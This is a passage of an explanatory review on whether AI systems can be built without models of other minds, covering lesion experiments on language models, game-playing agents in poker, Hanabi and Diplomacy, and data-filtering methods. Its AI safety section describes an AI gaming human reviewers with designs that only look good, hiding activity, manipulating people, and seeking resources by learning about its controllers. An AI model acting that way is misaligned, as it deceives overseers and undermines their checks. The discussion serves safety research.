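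These results don't show that the models lack components specialized for beliefs. As in brain imaging, a selective unit may not contribute to the answer, and comparing beliefs with photographs misses anything that handles both, such as the attention heads Sahin found.

The difference in activity can also be very small. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network whose training encourages neighboring units to respond alike. Selectivity, measured as the difference between average responses relative to their spread, was 0.54 for the network's mathematics-selective units but only 0.15 for its belief-selective units. If the responses follow a bell curve, a belief-selective unit would respond more strongly to a random belief story than to a random control story only about 54% of the time.

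### Twenty models and a larger set of stories

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write roughly 1,400 new stories to address the shortage, based on material from brain-imaging studies. Their main set compares stories about false beliefs and desires with stories about outdated photographs, descriptions of people and objects, and physical causes, such as a soda bottle shattering in a freezer because the liquid expands. Their other sets cover irony and deceit, motives in games about money, and intentions behind harmful acts.

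They chose up to 1% of the units in each of 20 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and set them to zero. As a control, they disabled the same number of units that showed the least difference between the two kinds of story. They then tested three areas:

- Theory of mind, including beliefs, emotions and intentions.
- Pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, for example when someone is being ironic.
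- General language, using one test of grammar and one of whether a sentence follows from another.

Averaged over all the models and methods of choosing units, the targeted damage lowered scores on theory of mind and pragmatics more than the control damage did. General language scores showed no credible drop. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that theory of mind and pragmatics share mechanisms. Scores in the two areas also correlate across 48 undamaged models (r = 0.68).

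The targeted damage reduced theory of mind only slightly more than the control damage did, though. The estimated drop was 0.25, just 0.06 more than the drop from the control damage. If these estimates are in log-odds, as is normal for such analyses, a model that started at 75% would fall to about 70% after the targeted damage and to about 71% after the control damage. Most of the loss therefore came from disabling that many units, regardless of which ones they were.

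One of the six predictions also failed. The researchers expected the targeted damage to hurt pragmatics more than general language, but the difference wasn't credible. The estimated drop in general language was 0.13, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.10 to a drop of 0.35. This interval includes a drop as large as the one in theory of mind, so the study is only weak evidence that general language was unharmed.

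The results depended heavily on which stories the researchers used to choose the units. In the table, larger numbers mean a larger loss, and an asterisk marks the effects that were credibly different from zero:

| Stories used to choose the units | Loss in theory of mind | Additional to the control damage | Loss in general language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.34* | 0.27* | 0.20 |
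| Motives in money games | 0.59* | 0.49* | 0.36* |
| Intentions behind harmful acts | 0.19* | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Irony and deceit | 0.14* | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The stories about money games damaged theory of mind the most, but they also caused the only credible loss in general language. The stories about false beliefs and desires gave the best combination, a fairly large loss in theory of mind beyond the control and no credible loss in general language.

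The damage also affected entity tracking. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this in 13 of the models by describing what several boxes contain and asking what is in one of them, a task that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. For most ways of choosing which units to damage, including using false-belief stories, performance fell more on this test than on theory of mind or pragmatics. Analogies, such as matching "clothing: jacket" with "bird: pigeon," were less affected or followed a different pattern, so the damage didn't lower every kind of reasoning equally.

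This is a serious problem for the idea that belief reasoning can be removed without harming a model's understanding of the world, because what is in a box is among the most basic facts about the world that a story can contain. A model that loses track of what is in the boxes also can't predict much about machines or materials from a description.

It also fits the finding in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) that models handle such facts by retrieving the relevant words from across the text when they answer, rather than by updating a picture of the scene as they read. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found in questions about beliefs work similarly. If both kinds of question depend on the same retrieval, damaging it would harm performance on both, as well as the ability to copy a passage.

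Shared retrieval doesn't rule out a separate step for beliefs, such as working out what Bob could see. If that step exists, these experiments mostly missed it and damaged the retrieval that comes before or after it.

### Damage that mostly spared other reasoning

The clearest separation so far comes from a method that measures how much each neuron affects the answer instead of how active it is. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, divided into language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and logic), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

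Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer. In a social pair, someone either takes credit for another person's work, which makes that person angry, or helps with a flat tire, which makes them grateful. In a physical pair, sunlight falls either on a calm lake, which reflects it, or on plowed earth, which absorbs it. The researchers estimated the importance of each neuron by multiplying two numbers:

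importance = (change in the neuron's activity between the two problems) × (effect of that activity on the choice of answer)

A neuron that is very active in both problems gets a low score, because its activity can't explain why the answers differ.

Han and colleagues then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and disrupted them while the model did another. They replaced the activity of each neuron with its activity on the other problem in the pair. If the neurons help the model distinguish the lake from the plowed earth, for example, the model should now tend to give the wrong answer. The average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

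| Neurons chosen for | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The table shows a double dissociation. Disrupting neurons for social reasoning harmed social reasoning most, and disrupting neurons for physical reasoning harmed physical reasoning most. Setting the neurons to zero and setting them to their average activity gave similar results. GPT-2, a much weaker model that understands words about people and objects but can't do the reasoning tasks, didn't show the separation between the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the separation depends on how capable models reason and not just on the vocabulary of the tasks.

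Several differences may explain why this method separated abilities better than functional localization did. It selects neurons for their effect on answers, and the share of neurons it disrupts is a tenth as large. The other studies also disabled units in the output of whole layers, which later layers use for many purposes. Han and colleagues disrupted neurons inside the layers, and these may have narrower effects. Their models were also larger on average, and larger models may have more specialized parts.

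Even so, the social neurons are the weakest case in the table. Disrupting them lowered scores on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, so the models kept most of their social reasoning. The damage to other abilities could become important if someone tried to remove the rest. If the ratio between the two losses stayed the same, lowering social reasoning by 30 points would lower other abilities by about 7.6 points, but the ratio could change as more neurons were disrupted.

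Social reasoning also involves more than belief attribution, so a model could get worse at predicting anger or gratitude and still correctly predict where a mistaken character will look for a marble. The 2.0-point loss is an average over language, formal and physical tasks, so the loss in physical reasoning alone could have been larger.

### Deciding what has a mind

Changing how readily a model attributes minds to things doesn't necessarily change how well it reasons about beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) compared three models' answers with and without the influence of safety training, which developers use partly to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious or to have feelings.

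Without its influence, the models' mind ratings for chatbots, machines and natural things such as the ocean rose by more than 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings for animals rose by 1.6 points, and the models were more likely to describe themselves as conscious. Their scores on three tests of theory of mind and on MMLU did not change significantly. The change closest to significance was a 4-point drop on a test of nested beliefs (p = 0.063), so a small effect remains possible.

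Deciding whether something has a mind is different from working out what it believes, although psychologists often regard seeing minds in objects as an extension of theory of mind. Someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can still predict that the ghost in a story will search the attic for a chest, because it doesn't know that the family moved it. Conversely, someone could believe that the ocean has feelings and fail the Sally-Anne task.

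Kim and colleagues' finding suggests that a model can deny that machines have minds and still be just as good at tracking what its users believe. This is useful to developers who want chatbots to make fewer claims about consciousness without becoming worse at understanding people. The finding isn't evidence that belief attribution itself can be removed, since the models kept it throughout.

### Tests that are still missing

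None of these experiments measured how well a damaged model predicts physical events that depend on what someone believes. Han and colleagues tested physical reasoning, but whether a lake reflects sunlight doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A better test would have the model predict which drawer will be open after James has looked for his keys. A model that had lost only belief reasoning should get this wrong when James is mistaken about where the keys are, but should still correctly predict what happens to them if the drawer falls on the floor.

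The researchers didn't test planning over many steps either. A model might need belief reasoning for planning even when it works alone, for instance to keep what it expects to find separate from what it has found. This is plausible because the attention heads that Sahin found aren't specific to beliefs. Damage to belief reasoning might instead impair planning only when other people can interfere with the plan.

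Studies also haven't tested how damaging a model's belief reasoning affects its forecasts of large groups' behavior, such as rush-hour traffic or bank runs. Someone could forecast traffic from past traffic without modeling any driver's beliefs. A bank run is harder to forecast this way, because people withdraw their money when they believe that others will do the same.

Such tests would have to report results separately for events that involve no people, people with true beliefs, and people with false beliefs. Free removal predicts large losses only in the last group. Those losses could almost disappear in an average over all predictions, as in the earlier example of the moved toy.

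## What do game-playing agents lose without models of other players?

In games, researchers can measure how much a model of other players helps by comparing the scores of agents built with and without one. This avoids the damage to other abilities that comes from disabling units inside a language model. When two players have directly opposed interests, an agent can beat top professionals without modeling its particular opponent. But an agent that has to cooperate can lose almost all its points if it has the wrong expectations about its partners.

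### Playing safely against anyone

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player wins exactly what the other loses. In a balanced game of this kind, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with double stakes whenever either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays rock then loses one point 40% of the time and wins two points 20% of the time, for an average of zero. Always playing paper or scissors also averages zero, so even an opponent who knows the strategy can't profit from it.

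An agent can learn an equilibrium strategy through self-play, playing against copies of itself, without any data about people. But that strategy can miss winnings against predictable opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, it averages zero against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit could win a point every round with paper.

Poker is harder because the cards are hidden. Brown and colleagues' poker agent, ReBeL, tracks the probability that each player holds each possible hand. Suppose each player gets one card from a deck of 52, and a player's strategy is to raise 80% of the time with an ace and 20% of the time with anything else. When that player raises, the probability that they hold an ace goes from about 8% to 25%. For this simplified game, ReBeL would track 104 probabilities, 52 for each player.

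ReBeL doesn't have access to a real opponent's strategy, so it uses the strategies it calculates for both players. From these, it estimates how likely a player following them is to hold particular cards, and what each player could infer about the other's cards. These probabilities don't describe what the actual opponent is thinking, and they don't account for an opponent who has misremembered a bet. ReBeL still beat the professional Dong Kim over 7,500 hands.

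An agent that relies too heavily on the assumed strategy can be exploited. If it assumes that its opponent plays rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%, always playing paper is a best reply. But an opponent who expected this could play scissors every time and win two points a round. ReBeL avoids this by picking a random step of its calculation and assuming that both players use the strategies from that step. Its choices may be lopsided in any one game, but they average out to roughly an equilibrium.

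In large games, agents only approximate an equilibrium, which leaves weaknesses that opponents can exploit. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. DORA had an average score of 78% against top human players, but an agent trained only to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time.

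### Ignoring what a partner's move implies

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to play the cards of each color in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can spend a limited supply of tokens on hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's green cards.

Agents that learn through self-play invent conventions. For example, "green" may come to mean "play this card." Each training run produces different conventions, so agents from separate runs misunderstand each other.

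Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, designed a training method that prevents this. The agent interprets every past move as if a random player had made it, but assumes that both players will play well from now on. A random player would be just as likely to say "green" whether or not the card was playable, so the agent learns only that the card is green. Training works as follows:

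1. Random players play many games, and a network learns to estimate a player's hidden hand from what that player has observed.
2. When the agent considers a move, it samples a possible hand from this estimate.
3. It simulates the move and then the partner's reply, using the strategy it is currently learning.
4. It adjusts its estimate of the move's value toward the points scored in the simulation plus the estimated value of the resulting position.
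5. It repeats this until the strategy settles. The result is the level 1 strategy.

Formally, the agent values its situation after observing a history h at

V(h) = Σₛ P₀(s | h) V₁(s).

P₀(s | h) is the probability of the full state s, including the hidden cards, if random players made all the past moves. V₁(s) is the expected score from that state if both players use the new strategy from then on. Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has only one solution for a given starting strategy, so separately trained agents should be compatible. To train level 2, they replace the random players with level 1 players, so the agent can infer something from a sensible partner's choice of move. They repeat this for higher levels.

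"Off-Belief Learning" first tests its method on a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents used the light as a code, so they scored 10 when their codes matched and −10 when they didn't. Off-belief agents showed Bob the pet and always scored 5. Agents that expected their partner's *future* moves to be random as well ended the game for 1 point.

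The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi:

| Training method | Copy of itself | Separately trained agent | Imitator of human players | Agent that hints by color |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 18.74 |
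| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 21.78 |

Other-Play is an earlier method that prevents only some arbitrary conventions, such as treating one color differently from the rest. The SAD agents used a different network, so their scores aren't exactly comparable.

Level 1 scored about three points lower than level 4, both with a copy of itself and with the imitator of human players. An agent that ignores what its partner's choices imply therefore loses roughly that much in Hanabi. The self-play agents lost far more with unfamiliar partners because they read unintended meanings into their partners' moves.

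However, Level 1 does not show how an agent would do without any model of its partner, because it still simulates how the partner will respond to a hint, based on what the partner can see. Without this simulation, it would have no reason to give hints.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) still uses this hierarchy to locate conventions in the play of people and AI agents. Conventions also affect how people perceive an agent. *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which 41% of people thought a Hanabi agent was human when it used implied meanings, compared with 24% for a baseline agent.

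### Diplomacy with human partners

The full version of Diplomacy has seven players, who need temporary allies to make progress. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. All seven players move at once, so allies have to anticipate each other's orders, and in the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues also trained DORA on this version without human data. DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games, which is somewhat below an equal share of 14.3%. SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. DORA agents from two separate training runs also did badly against each other, scoring 3% and 7.5% when one played six copies of the other.

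DORA does model other players, but its model predicts that they will play as it does. These results therefore show the harm from having a wrong model rather than no model.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave an agent called Diplodocus a model of how people play. It predicts that player i will choose the strategy πᵢ that maximizes

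u(πᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here u is the player's expected score, τᵢ is a strategy learned by imitating human games, and D measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ. Lowering λ moves the prediction away from typical human play and toward whatever scores best. Diplodocus models the other players with a mixture of λ values but uses a small one for its own play.

In a tournament, each agent played 50 games, each against six people. DORA averaged 13%, and two versions of Diplodocus averaged 26% and 27%. An agent trained to play well against imitated humans averaged 23%, too close to Diplodocus to establish which was better.

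In games among a range of AI agents, one that began by imitating people and then trained through self-play still scored only 15%, compared with 28–29% for Diplodocus. Its moves had drifted away from those of human players during self-play, whereas Diplodocus's training kept pulling it back toward human play.

Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, added conversation in 2022. It predicts each player's moves from the board and from its messages with that player. Messages are private, so if Cicero and an ally agree to attack a third player, Cicero leaves that conversation out when it predicts the target's moves. It therefore accounts for the target's ignorance without a separate variable for what the target believes.

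Cicero's average score across 40 online games with people was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. That score reflects the whole system, including its planning and negotiation, so it doesn't measure how much Cicero gained from tracking who knew what.

### Learning a model of others from their behavior

Interactive POMDPs specify in advance how another agent might reason. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead trained a network, ToMnet, to learn this by watching agents move around small grids. It has three parts:

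- A character network summarizes how the agent behaved in earlier episodes.
- A mental state network summarizes what it has done in the current episode.
- A prediction network combines both summaries with the current scene to predict what the agent will do next.

ToMnet sees the whole grid, but some of the agents it watches see only part of it. It learned that these agents can act on false beliefs, and it passed a version of the Sally-Anne test. With further training, it could also report their beliefs. The researchers left out the mental state network for agents that chose moves at random with fixed probabilities. These agents don't respond to what they see, so their past behavior contains everything useful for predicting them.

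ToMnet only observes other agents, so it can't show whether modeling them helps an agent act. A 2022 study called SymmToM tested this. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) reports that SymmToM agents that modeled others' mental states did better than those that didn't, but worse than those given the true states.

### Removing the module that models others

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent on GPT-4 with a removable module for modeling other players. The module writes hypotheses in plain language, such as "this opponent always plays rock," and uses each one to predict the opponent's next move. It then updates the hypothesis's value V:

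V ← V + 0.3 (r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, and a single mistake would then reduce V to about 0.23.

The researchers compared this agent with one that was the same except that it made its plans without the module. Average rewards over five episodes were:

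| Game | Other player | With the module | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Always plays rock | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Always plays scissors | 63.8 | 14.4 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Plays whatever beats the agent's last choice | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always cooperates | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always defects | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Copies the agent's last choice | 52.5 | 42.2 |
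| Cooking together | Skilled partner | 628 | 403 |
| Cooking together | Unhelpful partner | 427 | 293 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more in any single round, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting. Defecting is the best reply both to someone who always cooperates and to someone who always defects, so identifying which one the agent faces doesn't help. Identifying a player who copies the agent's last choice does help, because cooperating then earns more over repeated rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, each of the three fixed habits has a different best reply, and the module's advantage against those opponents was large.

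The module may also help for reasons that have little to do with modeling others. An episode of rock-paper-scissors cost about $10 with the module and $4 without it, so the agent with the module also did more computation. The gap with an unhelpful cooking partner is also questionable evidence for the value of modeling others, since a simpler agent with neither the module nor a separate planning step scored 384 with the same partner.

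Cross and colleagues also tested a version that kept the scoring of hypotheses but removed the instructions to think about the other player's strategy. It did well against opponents that adapted but poorly against fixed ones. Cross and colleagues conclude that explicit theory of mind is crucial for recognizing fixed behavior. But an agent can notice that someone always plays rock just by counting their moves. This version also wrote long, unfocused hypotheses, which may better explain its poor results against fixed opponents.

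### Using beliefs is easier than inferring them

Game scores can rise without belief tracking improving. *MINDGAMES* (2026) notes that most game benchmarks for language models measure social reasoning only indirectly, through results such as win rates. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by using programmed opponents whose beliefs they could read directly. In each round of their game, both players choose one of two options. The seeker wins if the choices match, and otherwise the hider wins. The more sophisticated opponents keep an explicit estimate of what the language model will choose next.

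GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 96.3% of decisions when the researchers told it what its opponent believed, up from 66.7% when they didn't. This test had only 54 decisions, but the difference is large. In a separate test, asking GPT-5.4 to work out the opponent's belief before predicting its move didn't reliably improve the prediction. Its estimates of the belief were less accurate than always answering 50%, with an average squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.013.

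A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved at the game without learning to report beliefs accurately. After training on examples of good moves, its average score as seeker against one sophisticated opponent rose from −13.5 to 2.3 per 50-round match. A version trained on more detailed examples also played better, but its belief estimates were still less accurate than always answering 50%. The models may have had better information than they reported, but better play alone is weak evidence that an agent tracks beliefs.

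Other recent work suggests that language models are better at modeling their opponents when they have some support. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), language models played poker against each other, and only those with a memory of earlier hands came to predict their opponents. These agents also departed from game-theoretically optimal play. However, removing an agent's memory also removes other useful information, so this isn't a clean test of opponent modeling. *SOM* (2026) separates building a model of an opponent from using it to predict behavior. Separating these steps improved both predictions and decisions, and other agents could use the finished models.

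### When is the loss large?

We can calculate the most that an agent could gain by identifying the other player. Let θ be that player's habit or convention, and let u(a, θ) be the agent's expected score for action a. An agent that knows only how common each θ is loses

E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

compared with one that knows θ. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if opponents who always play rock, paper or scissors are equally common, the loss is one point per round. It is zero if the same action is best against everyone.

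In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can play an equilibrium strategy without modeling its opponent. It may win less than it could, but it won't lose on average. Cooperative games have no such guarantee, because a move that is sensible under one convention can be very bad if the agent's partner is following another.

The loss is smaller when partners can share facts directly. In the cat-and-dog game, partners who know each other's code score 10. Without a code, they can still score 5 if Alice gives up points to show the pet. If she couldn't show it, their best safe option would be to take the 1 point, so the loss would grow from 5 to 9.

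Much of this loss comes from not knowing a player's habits, which an agent can often learn by counting the player's past moves. Players' beliefs matter more when players have different information and that information changes during the game. An agent that couldn't account for these differences would expect a Diplomacy opponent to defend against an attack that only the attackers had discussed.

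## Could training keep knowledge of minds out of a capable system?

A Diplomacy agent that can't tell who knows about a planned attack will play badly. Some AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately building systems with this kind of ignorance, because a system that knows little about people should be bad at deceiving them. Experiments since 2025 show that developers can keep knowledge of a scientific topic out of a language model by filtering its training text, with little loss of its other abilities. Nobody seems to have tried this with knowledge of minds, which would be much harder to filter out because almost all text depends on what somebody knows, wants or believes.

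### Three proposals

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a proposal by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A "genie" is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user, and a behaviorist genie may model minds only in approved ways. For example, its developers might let it assume that people look for things where they last saw them, but not work out how to win over a particular engineer. It would still understand materials and technology extremely well.

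There are two main designs. In one, the AI detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and switches to an approved model. In the other, the AI can't improve itself, and its developers shape its abilities so that it is never much good at modeling people. The first design needs a reliable test for when the AI is modeling a person. The test also has to cover the many things that people partly affect, such as whether a drawer is open, which can depend on where somebody thought their keys were.

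Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue more broadly that researchers should put more effort into approaches to AI safety that don't rely on "human models". They use the term for models of what people prefer or approve of, and of how people think. Most practical approaches rely on such models because they train a system on human judgments.

In 2020, Evan Hubinger described a version called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal states to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. Hubinger pointed out that problems such as protein folding are valuable enough to make even such a limited system worth building.

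### Why ignorance of people might be safer

Kumar and Garrabrant's first reason is that people could check the system's work more independently. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and reviewers think the design looks good. If the AI knows about transit but not about reviewers, their approval is good evidence that the design is good. If it also knows what reviewers tend to approve of, it may have produced a bad design that looks good to them.

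In an invented example, half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82% chance of being good. If the AI learns enough about the reviewers to get 80% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 53%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, and whose score is then a worse measure of how well they know the subject.

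Avoiding human models doesn't completely solve this problem, because developers who keep rejecting designs that look bad and adjusting the system may eventually produce one whose mistakes they can't see. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect the pressure toward hidden mistakes to be weaker than it would be in a system that models its reviewers directly.

They have several other reasons:

- A system with a good psychological model of people could more easily hide its activity or manipulate them.
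- A bug could do more damage in a system that knows what people care about. In the extreme case, an error in a plus or minus sign could make it pursue the opposite.
- If a system cares about what people value, others could threaten those things to control it.
- A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Garrabrant later decided that the post had left out the strongest reason. In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant argued that overseers might learn to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people, but would find it much harder to distinguish honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking. Forbidding all thinking about people could therefore be easier than forbidding only the manipulative kind.

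This argument requires overseers to recognize when a system is modeling a mind. The experiments on small language models give mixed evidence that they could. Probes can read a character's belief from a model's activations, but some of the same attention heads also respond to outdated photographs, so an alarm on those heads would go off for photographs too.

### Can a useful system avoid modeling people?

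Human oversight gives a system a reason to model people. If raters reward bridge designs that look sound, a system can earn more reward by learning what they overlook. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant argued that this problem gets worse when people judge how a system reasons as well as whether its answer is right. Shah accepted this and guessed, as a rough illustration, that judging the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales system only about 1% more, since selling already requires understanding customers.

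Developers could instead let a computer check the answers, as it can with a mathematical proof. But then nobody would be checking how the system reached them. The system would also have to discover good reasoning rather than learn it from people, which Shah thought would be far harder. Garrabrant agreed that the system might reason in an alien way that people would find hard to understand.

Shah still thought a system's task matters more than who supervises it. A system for designing transistors would mainly learn about transistors, even with a person giving feedback. Shah therefore favored using AI for science and manufacturing over marketing, but saw no reason to give up human oversight to do so.

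A system can also pick up information about people without anyone intending it. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers. Shah used a similar point against the argument about independent checks. If a system's plans match what people want, it must have some information about what they want, which is already a partial model of people. A good transit design, for instance, depends on where people want to go.

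Engineering also often requires knowing what people will believe. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators concluded that the valve was closed. Even an AI that knew everything about valves could design the same light if it didn't know how operators would interpret it.

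People would also have to specify tasks for such a system very precisely, because it couldn't fill in missing details by modeling what they want. Hubinger added that it couldn't help with research on making AI do what people want. It might even make things worse by speeding up development of the technology for building more dangerous systems. A system that never models people could also still build another system that does.

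A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that people would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also thought that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, it has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble in some other way. According to Shah, a system somewhat smarter than people might be safe because it knew nothing about them, but a vastly smarter one that wanted more resources would have a reason to learn about the people who control those resources, and could do so quickly.

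Garrabrant's main explanation for why the idea hadn't caught on was that neither the post nor Garrabrant had offered a viable alternative. Garrabrant's example of a plan was to build an AI for science, use it to turn Jupiter into a computer, and use that computer to run a safe procedure that needs an enormous amount of computation. Garrabrant conceded that this example mostly draws attention to how unrealistic it is.

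Garrabrant and Shah both thought AI without human models probably wouldn't work. Garrabrant wanted people to study it anyway because the other plans also looked bad. Shah thought training with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. They disagreed mainly about how well people will be able to oversee AI. The evidence on belief reasoning can't settle that disagreement, but it can help with the earlier question of whether developers could build AI without human models if they wanted to.

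### Removing documents before training

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant is to remove the relevant documents from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology relevant to making weapons. They searched for documents containing at least two words from a list of technical terms and found about 8% of the main training set. They either removed all of these documents or, in a later stage of training, used a classifier to keep the harmless ones. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

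The filtered models did no better than chance on one of the two tests of the targeted knowledge. They showed no overall loss on tests of everyday physical reasoning, understanding short passages, or subjects outside biology. They also resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about it. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

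However, the filter removed a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) report that when the classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of those it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that losing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

The filtered models also kept their general ability to reason about the missing subject, though they lacked the facts. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the models understood it and applied it well.

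### Removing single words and phrases

A document about one subject can contain useful knowledge about another. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from the occasional French phrases in its English training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

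They trained a classifier to label each token by its context, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. They then used the labels in two ways. In one, the model could read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never saw them.

The second method was very effective. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of only about thirty. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which suggests the method may also work on larger models.

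The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't. The models could still recognize medical text, probably because it looked unfamiliar, so Rathi and Radford could train them to refuse medical questions. But they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

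Instead of hiding a subject from a model, developers can try to control where the model stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this during training. Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version on biology, using English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer for biology, including one of its 32 attention heads.
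2. When the model trains on a biology article, change only the reserved parameters.
3. On some of the other articles, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
4. On the remaining articles, train the whole model normally.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

This works better than filtering when some labels are wrong, because once the reserved part starts to specialize, it also tends to absorb biology from articles that nobody labeled as biology. In a separate test, the researchers tried to confine Spanish to a removable part but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from those tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about a million.

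The model's general performance fell by as much as if it had been trained with about 5% less computing power. Its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment also got worse, by more than when the researchers removed only the biology articles but by less than when they removed articles on all four subjects. Even so, the model lost more knowledge of biology than with either filter. Relearning that knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, about the same as with the stricter filter.

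*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks called experts and use only some of them for each token. Further training moves hazardous knowledge into a few experts that developers can then remove. The attention parameters stay fixed and shared throughout. This could make knowledge of minds harder to remove, because models rely heavily on attention heads to find a character's belief in a story.

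### Moonshot and hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot applied a similar idea to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the model's parameters and said it had reduced the model's hacking skills.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base model as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It may therefore have learned about cyberattacks before Moonshot removed anything, so this isn't a fair test of filtering data from the start of training.

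Hacking may also be harder to remove than medical knowledge because it relies on general skills. A model that can read code, find mistakes and plan several steps ahead can work out some attacks without having seen examples. Belief attribution is probably more like hacking. A model that can remember events, imagine alternatives and notice who was in the room already has most of the skills it needs to work out what someone believes.

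### Would filtering work for minds?

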